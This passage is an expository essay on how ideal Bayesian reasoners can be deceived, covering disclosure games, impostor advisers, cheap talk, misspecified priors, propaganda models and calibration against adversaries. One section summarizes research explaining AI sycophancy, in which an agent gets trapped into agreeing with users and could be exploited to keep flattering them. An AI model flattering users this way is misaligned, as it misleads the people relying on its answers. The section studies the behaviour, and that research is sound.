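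### Choosing what to disclose

Many senders can't design a test, but they already know something and can decide whether to reveal it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sender who can withhold information but can't lie may be unable to hide anything.

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He can prove the quality or say nothing, and the buyer pays whatever she expects the product to be worth. As Little explains, there is no equilibrium in which only sellers above 50 speak up. The buyer would then expect a silent seller's product to be between 0 and 50, averaging 25, so a seller with a quality of 40 would rather prove it. Once sellers between 25 and 50 speak up as well, the buyer expects 12.5 from a silent seller, so those above 12.5 have a reason to speak, and so on. In the end,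 only a seller with the worst possible product has nothing to gain from proving its quality.

The buyer learns the quality of every product by assuming the worst about any seller who keeps quiet, and she cannot be deceived in any of the four senses. This works only if she knows that the seller could prove the quality if he wanted to.

Suppose instead that half of the sellers don't know the quality of their products, and can't prove that they don't know. They have to stay silent, and an informed seller with a bad product can now pass for one of them. Let t be the quality below which informed sellers keep quiet. A seller whose quality is exactly t must be indifferent, so the buyer must pay t for the product of a silent seller. Out of 100 sellers, 50 are ignorant, and their products are worth 50 on average. Another t/2 are informed and have a quality below t, with an average of t/2. Therefore

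t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41. Every informed seller whose product is worth less than 41 stays silent, and the buyer values that product at 41. Informed sellers can still hide poor products when only a few sellers are ignorant. If 90% of sellers are informed, those with products worth less than 24 stay silent, and if 99% are informed, those with products worth less than 9 do.

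A seller who knows that his product is worth 5 can therefore sell it for 41. The buyer doesn't lose money on average, because she also pays 41 for the products of ignorant sellers, which are worth 50 on average. The concealment causes those ignorant sellers to lose an average of 9 per sale.

When a seller is silent, the buyer's credence in each quality below 41 rises by about 41%, and her credence in each quality above 41 falls by about 29%. Sellers who are hiding something therefore move her closer to the truth, while ignorant sellers with good products mislead her. Sobel still counts the concealment as deceptive, and he notes that withholding can be the only equilibrium when the receiver isn't sure that the sender is informed.

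The buyer expects a seller's silence to improve her credences and not to leave her worse off, so she remains unfoolable in the third and fourth senses. She could still do much better by finding out which sellers have had their products tested. Once she knows that a seller has the results, he gains nothing by withholding them.

### Earning trust and spending it

Most advice comes without proof, so the receiver has to judge the adviser by his record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies agents who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In Sobel's models, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even an enemy a reason to be helpful for a while, and Sobel describes when it is advantageous to exploit a good reputation.

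Suppose a reasoner will ask an adviser 21 yes-or-no questions. Each is equally likely to have either answer, and the last matters far more than the others. Nine out of ten advisers are honest, and the tenth is an impostor. Both kinds know all the answers. The impostor answers the first 20 questions truthfully and lies about the last. The reasoner knows all this, but not which kind of adviser it has.

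After twenty correct answers, the ideal reasoner's credence that the adviser is an impostor is still 0.1, because an impostor was certain to give the same answers, which makes every likelihood ratio 1. Most people would trust the adviser completely by then, though the answers show only that he is well informed, not whose side he is on.

The reasoner takes his advice on the last question too, because it is 90% likely to be right. If he is an impostor, its credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as he intended, so he has deceived it. The reasoner was still right to listen, because it got twenty correct answers from an enemy and could only have guessed the last answer without advice. It therefore remains unfoolable in the third and fourth senses, though the wrong answer does more harm than the twenty correct ones did good if the last question was worth more than all the others put together.

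A good record is evidence of honesty only if some impostors lie early. If an impostor has a 10% chance of lying on each of the first twenty questions, only about 12% of impostors would get through all twenty without a lie. After twenty correct answers, the reasoner's credence that its adviser is an impostor would therefore drop from 10% to about 1.3%. An impostor who has waited this long benefits from the others' tendency to lie sooner, because the reasoner now has a good reason to trust him with more.

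The reasoner can protect itself by limiting what is at stake. Suppose the impostor earns a fee of 1 for each question as long as the reasoner trusts him, and values each later fee 5% less than the one before. An endless series of future fees is then worth 19 to him, so he won't give it up for a lie that gains him less. Provided that he really wants the fees, the reasoner is safe if it only asks questions on which lying would gain him less than 19. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyzes repeated games in which one side controls the stakes. Starting small may also lead impatient impostors to give themselves away while their lies can do little harm.

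Impostors can last much longer when honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is noisy. When a forecast fails, the public can't tell whether the forecaster lied or was unlucky. Insiders and gurus can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

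Suppose honest forecasters are right 70% of the time, and a dishonest one with equally good information reverses one forecast in five. He is then right 62% of the time. Each wrong forecast multiplies the odds that he is dishonest by only 1.27, and each correct one divides them by 1.13. It would typically take about 200 forecasts to reach a likelihood ratio of 19 against him, and he could slow this down by being honest whenever people became suspicious. Restricting trading by insiders would remove their motive to lie, and Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need to do this where truthfulness is hard to verify.

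Reputation can also help a sender keep to a fixed policy, such as the prosecutor's. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives conditions under which a player with a long future can do as well as if he had publicly bound himself to a strategy. Some Bayesian persuasion problems meet these conditions, as long as lying itself makes the sender slightly worse off.

### The price of suspicion

When messages don't directly affect payoffs, an ideal receiver can avoid being deceived by an outright enemy's messages by ignoring them. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford 2019) gives the argument for zero-sum games. If a message contained useful information, the receiver would use it to do better, and the sender would do worse. The sender would therefore prefer to say something uninformative. In any equilibrium, the messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them.

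Crawford (2001), *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, uses the Allied invasion of France in 1944 as an example. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to make the Germans expect a landing at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. In the model, the Allies choose which of the two places to attack and the Germans choose which to defend. Attacking a defended place gains the Allies nothing. Attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to them, and attacking an undefended Calais is worth more, say 1.4. If both sides are fully rational, the Allies attack Calais with probability 5/12 and the Germans defend it with probability 7/12. The Allies then expect to gain about 0.58, whatever they say beforehand.

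Little proves a related result for games that aren't zero-sum. Suppose a sender only wants the receiver to do more of something, he faces no penalty for what he says, and she can't check it. He will then send the most persuasive message whatever the truth is, so no message can persuade her.

A receiver who ignores every message can be fooled only in the first sense. She loses nothing by ignoring a sender whose interests are completely opposed to hers, because such a sender never wants to tell her anything useful, but she can lose a lot when their interests conflict only in part.

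Crawford and Sobel modeled such conflicts in 1982. Suppose an expert knows how much money a project needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. His client wants to spend exactly that amount, and he wants her to spend 10 more. She can't take his figures at face value, because he would then add 10 to each. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the amount is above or below 30. If he says "below", she spends 15, and if he says "above", she spends 65. When the true amount is exactly 30, he wants her to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he is indifferent between the two answers. For any other amount, he prefers to tell the truth.

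The average squared error in her spending is then about 308. It would be 833 if she ignored him and always spent 50, and 0 if he could prove the amount. If he also measures his losses by squared error, the vagueness raises his average loss by the same 308. Sobel points out that in games of this kind, the ability to lie tends to leave both sides worse off. With a disagreement of only 2, the expert could distinguish five ranges of amounts. With a disagreement of 25 or more, he couldn't tell her anything.

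Even the true messages sometimes leave the client worse off. If the project needs 31, the expert truthfully says "above" and the client spends 65 instead of the 50 she would have spent without his advice. She knows this will sometimes happen but still expects to do better by listening.

Senders can overcome suspicion if some messages take more effort to send when they are false. Little gives the example of education, which takes less effort for able and diligent students, so a degree can be a credible sign of ability. Suppose that 30% of senders have good news, and that each sender's gain equals the receiver's credence that his news is good. The effort of sending a signal is equivalent to a loss of 0.6 for senders with good news and 1.2 for those with bad news. Only senders with good news will send it, so the receiver learns the truth. But the average sender ends up with 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) =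 0.12, when he would have had 0.3 if nobody had sent any signals. The receiver's average credence in good news is 0.3 either way, so the effort of signalling is a pure loss to the senders as a group.

In practice, enemies do fool each other with messages that take little effort to send. Crawford also discusses an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting to ambush Cao Cao. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, takes it, and walks into the ambush. Crawford explains such cases by adding simple-minded players to the game. Suppose 60% of attackers always lie about their target, 20% always tell the truth, and both kinds always attack Calais. The other 20% are fully rational. Among defenders, 45% believe what they hear, 15% assume the opposite, and 40% are rational. The rational players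 know all these figures.

A rational attacker then announces Calais and attacks Normandy. This gains him 0.85 on average, compared with 0.63 if he announces Normandy and attacks Calais. A rational defender who hears "Calais" knows the attacker is equally likely to be truthful or rational. He defends Calais anyway, because he would lose 1.4 if Calais fell and only 1 if Normandy did. If the attacker is rational, the defender loses Normandy. The message does not mislead him, since it raises his credence in an attack on Normandy from 0.2 to 0.5, and he would have defended Calais without it. He loses because the attacker could predict what a rational defender would do.

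## When the truth is ruled out or cannot be told from a rival

The judge facing the prosecutor, the buyer facing the silent seller and the client facing the biased expert all had an accurate model of the sender. A receiver whose model is wrong can lose far more, and further evidence may increase the loss.

Suppose that three messengers come from the bridge, and all three say "open". As before, honest messengers are right 90% of the time, and enemy agents always say "open". Three reasoners hear these reports. Each starts with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is open and updates without a mistake, but they make different assumptions about the agents:

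| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| There are no agents | 729 | 0.999 |
| Each messenger separately has a one in five chance of being an agent | 35 | 0.97 |
| There is a one in five chance that all three are agents, and otherwise all are honest | 3.9 | 0.80 |

The last likelihood ratio comes from

P(three "open" | open) = 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 = 0.783

P(three "open" | closed) = 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 = 0.201

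The third messenger's report slightly lowers the credence of the reasoner that suspects joint control, from 0.803 to 0.796, because perfect agreement is a sign of control. By then, the reasoner's credence that the enemy controls all three messengers has roughly doubled, from 0.2 to 0.41.

These reasoners disagree about a matter of fact, which they can't settle by logic alone but might settle by experience. Over many bridges, half of them open, three messengers would all say "open" 36.5% of the time if there were no agents, 40% if agents worked separately, and 49% if the enemy controlled all three or none. A reasoner that gave each assumption some credence would gradually learn which was true, but one that was certain there were no agents would not, however many bridges it saw.

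### Convergence to the truth

Bayesians have often hoped that enough evidence will correct a poor starting point. The best-known support for this hope is a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1953. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, state it for an endless series of coin tosses. Let H be any claim that the complete series would settle, such as that the proportion of heads tends to one half. If the reasoner's credences are countably additive and it conditions on each toss in turn, then

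P(the credence in H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

The P at the front is the reasoner's own prior. The reasoner is certain that it will converge to the truth, just as Dawid's forecaster had to be certain of being calibrated, but it may be wrong. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one third of the time. He is therefore certain that he will end up with the right answer, but if the coin is fair, he will never find out.

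Less dogmatic priors do much better, at least with coins. A reasoner can't give positive credence to every possible bias, because there are uncountably many, but can give some to every range of biases, however narrow. The statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that such a reasoner will become ever more confident in values close to the true bias, whatever that is, except in a set of toss sequences that has probability zero given that bias. The same holds for dice and anything else with a finite number of possible outcomes.

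This protection disappears when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances of the outcomes, some prior gives positive credence to every region around the first, yet makes the reasoner ever more certain of the second when the first is true. So a reasoner can keep an open mind about the truth, in one reasonable sense, and still converge to a falsehood. With other priors, the reasoner converges to the truth in every such case, but coherence doesn't require the reasoner to have one of them.

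### The charge of immodesty

Belot thinks Doob's theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. His argument concerns questions that no finite amount of evidence can settle. Suppose the reasoner can see the bridge for itself every day and wants to know whether it will eventually close for good. It gives a credence of 0.5 to "no", in which case a fair coin toss determines each day whether the bridge is open. It gives the other 0.5 to "yes", in which case daily coin tosses determine this until the permanent closure begins. The reasoner thinks a permanent closure would have a 1/2 chance of starting on the first day, a 1/4 chance of starting on the second, and so on.

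If the bridge is open on day 10, the odds that it will ever close for good drop to 1 to 1,024. If it then stays closed for 15 days, the reasoner becomes more than 95% confident that it has closed for good. If it opens again on day 26, the odds drop to 1 to 67 million, but 27 closed days in a row would bring the reasoner's confidence back above one half. Whoever controls the bridge can repeat this forever, as long as each closure lasts longer than the whole record before it. The reasoner would then change its mind endlessly, even though it gives that outcome a probability of zero, because a fair coin is practically certain to eventually stop producing such long runs.

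Belot proves that a different prior would not solve the problem. For a question of this type, every prior fails to settle on the truth for infinitely many sequences of observations, so a prior adjusted to handle some of them will still fail on others. If the prior is one under which further observations could always change the reasoner's answer, it fails on what topologists regard as almost all sequences. We can picture this as a game in which two players take turns deciding what happens at the bridge for as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can make sure that the reasoner never settles.

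Belot accepts that any other method of answering the question would have similar failures. He objects that a Bayesian is not even allowed to suspect that their own method will fail. Someone could sensibly choose a prior and still think that the data might mislead them, but the theorem implies that a Bayesian must give zero credence to being "fooled in the long run".

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the charge does not affect Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule about endless lists of possibilities that de Finetti also rejected. Without that rule, a coherent reasoner may doubt that it will converge. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend this reply. They point out that several critics took Belot to say that reasoners must have such doubts, when he needs only the weaker claim that they may. They also show that for every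 countably additive prior there is a merely finitely additive one that gives the same probabilities to every finite series of observations, but assigns probability 1 to the set of sequences that topologists call typical.

It is doubtful whether anyone should want to be modest in this way. By the topologists' standard, sequences in which the proportion of heads tends to one half are rare, although a fair coin is certain to produce one. In a sequence that is typical by that standard, the proportion swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with the view that topology has nothing to do with how confident one should be.

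The dispute also concerns only the infinite long run. A reasoner with a credence of 0.95 in a claim today gives a 5% chance to being wrong about it, and Doob's theorem allows this. But Belot's second player shows why probability zero would be a poor estimate when an enemy runs the bridge and can calculate the reasoner's credences.

### Certainty in a falsehood

Gong and colleagues have another objection to giving up countable additivity. They call a sequence of observations *deceptive* for a claim if the reasoner's credence converges to 1 when the claim is false, or to 0 when it is true. This is a special use of the word, since nobody need have arranged the observations. Being deceived this way is worse than endlessly changing one's mind, because the reasoner can't tell such certainty from certainty in a truth.

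Deceptive sequences exist even for ordinary reasoners. Many Bayesians, for example, treat the order of coin tosses as irrelevant, so that reordering a series doesn't change its probability. If their credences are also countably additive, they are certain that the proportion of heads will settle to some value. They will stay certain of this whatever they see, even if the proportion never settles. An ordinary reasoner gives such deceptive sequences a total probability of zero.

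The priors that Nielsen and Stewart recommend can give the set of typical sequences a positive probability. Gong and colleagues combine an ordinary prior with a finitely additive one that assigns this set probability 1. Suppose the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1, and let H be the claim that the proportion of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The reasoner starts with a credence of 0.1 in H. That credence stays above zero only while the tosses follow one particular sequence, and the reasoner is certain that they will eventually depart from it. Once they do, its credence in H is zero and stays there, even if H is true.

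This reasoner initially gave itself a 10% chance of becoming certain of a falsehood. Once it is certain, it makes every decision as if that chance had never existed. Gong and colleagues write, "Certainty is certainty, full stop." The reasoner can't use its earlier doubt to lower its confidence, because its credence already takes all its evidence into account.

Nielsen and Stewart have shown that coherent doubts about convergence are possible, which answers Belot's challenge as they understand it. But this does not seem to be much of an improvement, because a doubt that disappears before the reasoner has to act on it gives no protection against error. Choosing a finitely additive prior that gives typical sequences a probability of 1 from the beginning would not help either. Gong and colleagues note that a reasoner with this prior is certain in advance that the proportion of heads will swing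 forever, and no series of tosses can change its mind.

### When the truth is missing

Conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, but it can raise a very small credence. Suppose again that the reasoner gives 1% credence to all the messengers being agents. If every report is "open", it will think this as likely as not after about 47 reports. If it started with a credence of one in a million, it would need about 158.

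A reasoner can also leave out the true hypothesis by never thinking of it. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, credence then concentrates on the hypotheses that predict frequencies closest to the true ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The closest hypothesis can still give the right answer to the question that matters. Suppose the bridge is closed and the reasoner is certain there are no agents. It expects 90% of reports to be "open" if the bridge is open, and 10% if it is closed. If one messenger in five is an agent, 28% of reports will be "open". This is closer to 10% than to 90%, so the reasoner, though still wrong about the messengers, correctly becomes certain that the bridge is closed. If half of the messengers are agents, 55% of reports will be "open", and the reasoner becomes certain that the bridge is open.

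The enemy therefore needs more than four agents in nine messengers, or about 44%, to deceive this reasoner in the long run. Against a reasoner that allows for one agent in five, it needs about 61%. Allowing for some deception gives the reasoner some protection even when it underestimates the amount, but an enemy with enough agents can still deceive it.

### Evidence that depends on the reasoner's choices

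So far the reasoner has only watched and listened. When its own actions determine what it observes, a false assumption can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Epistemic Traps* to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Their framework, borrowed from economics, describes an agent that acts as well as possible given its beliefs but has no hypothesis that matches the world.

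In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between agreeing with a user and giving an honest correction. The user approves of agreement with one probability and of honesty with another. The agent wants approval but doesn't know either probability. It wrongly assumes that the two must add up to 1, so it cannot represent a user who likes both. If agreement wins approval 60% of the time, it concludes that honesty would win approval 40% of the time.

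Suppose that the user actually approves of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and goes on agreeing. An agent that is always honest sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. Both habits confirm themselves. If the agent mixes the two, its best estimate for the approval of agreement is

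(share of agreement) × 0.6 + (share of honesty) × 0.2

This is above one half if it agrees more than 75% of the time, and then it will prefer to agree.

If the user rarely approves of anything, the agent keeps switching between agreement and honesty. Suppose agreement wins approval 30% of the time and honesty 40%. An agent that agrees will infer that honesty would get 70%, and switch. It then sees 40%, infers that agreement would get 60%, and switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that if honesty wins approval more than half the time and agreement less than half, honesty is the only behavior that can last. An agent that knew the true figures would be honest whenever honesty won approval more often.

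A party that wanted flattery could exploit such an agent without lying to it. Once the agent was in the habit of agreeing, the party would only have to approve of agreement a little more than half the time to keep it agreeing, even if the party was more pleased with honesty on the rare occasions when the agent was honest.

Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reproduced the predicted regions of behavior. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the models treat agreement and honesty as opposites, because other processes could lead to the same behavior.

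An agent can also be trapped without a missing hypothesis. It might treat the two approval rates as unrelated, expect honest replies to get approval 40% of the time, and care only about the next reply. If agreeing gets approval 60% of the time, the agent will never try honesty and never discover that honest replies get approval 80% of the time. An agent that cared about the future might experiment, unless it thought the experiment too dangerous. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter described priors of this kind in 2015 and called them dogmatic. Their agent considers every computable environment possible, but it expects disaster if it departs from a certain course of action. As long as that course yields enough reward, the agent sticks to it and never learns that the disaster wouldn't have happened.

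### Misleading with true results

A sender can also exploit a receiver's false assumptions by choosing which true facts to pass on. In 1954, a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasized research favorable to smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test how well such a strategy could work on people who update by Bayes's rule.

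In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A is known to succeed half the time. Treatment B succeeds a little more often, say 55% of the time, but no one knows whether its rate is 55% or 45%. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times, say ten, and shares the result with some colleagues. Policy makers do no research. They start out thinking A is probably better, and each hears directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows all the policy makers only the ones that make B look worse than A.

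The propagandist invents nothing and does not influence the scientists. Yet under many settings, the scientists all become more than 99% confident in B while the policy makers become almost certain of A.

Suppose twenty scientists each test B in ten trials, and its true success rate is 55%. On average, about 26% of their studies will have fewer than five successes. If a policy maker hears directly from ten of the scientists, their reports multiply the policy maker's odds on B by about 7 in a typical round. But the propagandist has about five unfavorable studies to pass on, and these divide the odds by about 24. The policy maker would have to hear directly from at least sixteen of the twenty scientists to converge on the truth in the long run.

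Larger studies weaken the propagandist, because fewer of them point the wrong way by chance. Adding more scientists can help it if policy makers still listen to the same number of them, because it then has more results that point the wrong way to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also considered a propagandist that does its own research and publishes only what suits it. This propagandist does best with the smallest possible studies. If it has the money for 1,000 trials, it should run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures.

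Even people without an agenda can have a similar effect. In another version, policy makers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still move towards the truth, because the results favoring B are stronger on average, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The policy makers are not ideal reasoners, although Weatherall and colleagues describe them as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. They treat each result from the propagandist as if it were an ordinary study that had happened to reach them. Like the prisoner who thought only about the name he had heard, they ignore how they got the information. In the main version, they even count a result twice if a scientist has already told them about it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed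 this double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern was similar.

Suppose the propagandist shares five studies of B, three with four successes out of ten and two with three. A policy maker who takes them at face value will divide the odds on B by about 17, which lowers a credence of 25% to 2%. An ideal reasoner might know that there were twenty studies and that the propagandist would have shared every unfavorable one. It can then infer that the other fifteen had at least five successes each, which would be much less likely if B were worse than A. This reasoner multiplies the odds on B by about 24, and its credence rises from 25% to 89%.

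So the propagandist's selection can reveal the truth to a receiver who knows how the studies were chosen, much as the seller's silence revealed that the product was poor. But the inference depends on the number of studies. If there had been only eight, the five unfavorable ones would have been good evidence against B, dividing the odds by about 5. A propagandist can therefore benefit from hiding how much research exists.

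Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could change how they update to allow for exaggerated or filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarization. Instead of such a rule, an ideal reasoner needs hypotheses about how the propagandist selects results, including one that is close to the truth.

### The demon

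There are also cases where the reasoner has thought of the truth and given it a reasonable credence, but the evidence can't help. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagined a powerful and cunning demon who devoted all his energy to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and everything else he seemed to perceive were illusions. Suppose that the demon produces exactly the experiences that a real world would have produced. Then for any evidence E,

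P(E | demon) / P(E | real world) = 1

The odds between the two hypotheses never change. If the reasoner starts out thinking the real world is a million times more probable than the demon, it will always think so. Evidence against a third possibility can still change its credence in each hypothesis, but both change by the same factor.

This works only if the demon is a perfect imitator. Suppose ten reports arrive from the bridge and nine are "open". This set of reports is about 40 times more probable from honest messengers at an open bridge than from a demon who chose each report by tossing a coin. The reports are therefore evidence against a demon who was equally likely to send any sequence.

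Statisticians meet the same problem in more ordinary cases and call it nonidentifiability. In Belot's example, someone hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to say whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses can reveal the coin's bias but not its value. Doob's theorem does not apply to such questions, because even an infinite series of observations would not answer them. The reasoner therefore need not be certain that it will learn the truth, and Belot accepts that Bayesians can be suitably modest here.

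If the demon keeps up the imitation forever, the reasoner will predict its own future experiences as well as it would have in a real world. It will be wrong only about what causes them. A demon who plans to stop one day is more of a threat. Until that day, the reasoner's experiences don't change the odds it gives to this demon over a real world, just as twenty correct answers gave it no evidence about whether its adviser was an impostor who would lie only on the last question.

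An enemy at the bridge can come close to being such a demon. Suppose that the bridge is closed, and that the reasoner gives 1% credence to the enemy controlling every messenger. It thinks that the messengers are otherwise all honest. An enemy that made all of them say "open" would eventually arouse suspicion. A cleverer enemy has them say "closed" one time in ten, as honest messengers would at an open bridge. If the reasoner has foreseen this trick, and thinks the enemy would use it whether the bridge was open or closed, its credences change as follows:

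| Hypothesis | At the start | After many reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, messengers honest | 0.495 | 0.980 |
| Bridge open, messengers controlled | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Bridge closed, messengers controlled | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Bridge closed, messengers honest | 0.495 | 0.000 |

The reasoner becomes 99% confident that the bridge is open. It considered the right hypothesis from the beginning, and its credence in that hypothesis has doubled, but no further reports can raise it above 1%. Only evidence that the enemy doesn't control could do that, and a victim of Descartes's demon has no such evidence because the demon controls all of it.

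## Deceivers who can predict the reasoner

Descartes's demon imitates an ordinary world, so its victim still predicts its own experiences correctly. An enemy that knows exactly how the reasoner thinks can make those predictions wrong too. Suppose the enemy controls a bridge, and every morning the reasoner forms a credence that the bridge will be open at noon. The enemy knows the reasoner's prior and has seen everything the reasoner has seen, so it can calculate the same credence. It then opens the bridge if the credence is below one half and keeps it closed otherwise.

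The reasoner's credence is then at least 0.5 away from the truth every day, so its squared error is at least 0.25. It could have done as well, and usually better, by ignoring all the evidence and staying at 0.5. The enemy makes the credence wrong by changing the bridge, so it doesn't need to send false reports.

For example, suppose the reasoner assumes that the bridge has the same unknown chance of being open each day, and starts out regarding every chance as equally likely. After n days, on r of which the bridge was open, its credence for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first six days go like this:

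| Day | Credence in "open" | Bridge | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Closed | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Open | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Closed | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/5 | Open | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Closed | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3/7 | Open | 0.33 |

Because all its hypotheses treat the days as independent, this reasoner will never notice that the bridge opens every other day, although a child soon would. A reasoner with a wider prior would notice, but once it was 90% confident that the bridge would open, the enemy would keep the bridge closed, and the squared error that day would be 0.81.

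Adding this enemy to the list of hypotheses doesn't help the reasoner. Each day the reasoner gives what actually happens a credence of at most one half, so its prior for the events of the first n days is at most 1/2ⁿ. For twenty days, that is less than one in a million. For the whole infinite sequence it is zero, even though the ideal reasoner is logically omniscient and can work out the sequence as easily as the enemy can. If the reasoner changed its prior to include the sequence, the enemy would calculate the new credences and produce a different sequence.

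### From Putnam to Legg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963, in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, to argue against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam required an adequate method to eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and also required that a computer be able to carry out the method. No method can meet both conditions, because if a computer can calculate the method's credences, it can also generate a sequence that goes against them every time. That sequence is a computable pattern the method never detects.

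One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate method should too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it, and that an adequate method need not detect patterns of this kind. Putnam also thought that scientists escape his argument by using the first proposed theory that fits the data, since they will eventually settle on any true computable theory that somebody proposes. But Sterkenburg points out that if a definite computable rule determines which theories are proposed, the same construction defeats the method, and if no such rule does, the method is incomplete.

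Dawid encountered a related problem in 1982. A coherent forecaster, like the one who kept guessing temperatures too low, can't correct himself for past misses. Dawid disliked a theory that required people to give zero probability to their own miscalibration, which clearly could happen. The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated whatever the weather did. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a prior exists.

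Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, gave a one-page proof that no prior guarantees calibration. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points above the forecast when the forecast is at most 50%, and 100% minus the forecast otherwise. A forecast of 30% then goes with an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% with a 20% chance. The true chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value he keeps using, yet he is certain that he is calibrated. Belot notes that no forecasting system can pass even a very weak test for every sequence, one that sorts days only by whether the forecast was at least 50%.

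Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, didn't think this counted against coherence. A person can coherently be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day, though Kadane expected such a person to be proved wrong within days. Coherence requires only that a person's opinions fit together, so it was never meant to guarantee good forecasts.

An enemy needs to be only slightly more powerful than a computable predictor to deceive it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg shows that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, and that this sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The enemy's program can consist of a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to do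 the opposite. If the predictor takes up a billion bits, the enemy needs perhaps a few hundred more. It also needs hardly any more computing time, since reversing a prediction takes almost none.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. A simple program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help much, because the deceiver can choose whichever outcome the predictor gives the lower probability.

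### Tossing a coin to stay calibrated

The enemy at the bridge needs to know the reasoner's credence before it acts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses its forecasts partly at random can make its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as it likes, whatever the enemy does. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which the enemy sees everything the forecaster does except the randomization. The enemy may know the method and every past forecast, but it has to decide what to do with the bridge before it learns the forecast drawn that day.

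According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022), several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the first version. Hart gives a short proof. If the forecaster knew the enemy's strategy, it could announce the true chance each day, rounded to the nearest value on a list, and would be calibrated in the long run. So the forecaster has a good reply to every enemy strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which covers finite games where both sides may randomize, the forecaster must then have a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. Hart shows that it can bring its expected error down to 10% within 1,000 days, and to 1% within a million.

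The proof doesn't show how to find the strategy, but Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain how to choose forecasts so that new errors tend to cancel old ones. Suppose the bridge has been open on four more days than expected when the forecast was 0.4, and on four fewer days than expected when it was 0.5. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts. If the bridge is open, this adds 0.6 to the first discrepancy or takes 0.5 off the second, depending on the coin. If it is closed, this takes 0.4 off the first or adds 0.5 to the second. Either way, the total discrepancy grows by an average of only 0.05, and it would grow more slowly if the two forecasts were closer together. An enemy that saw the result of the toss could open the bridge after every 0.4 and close it after every 0.5, which would add at least 0.5 a day.

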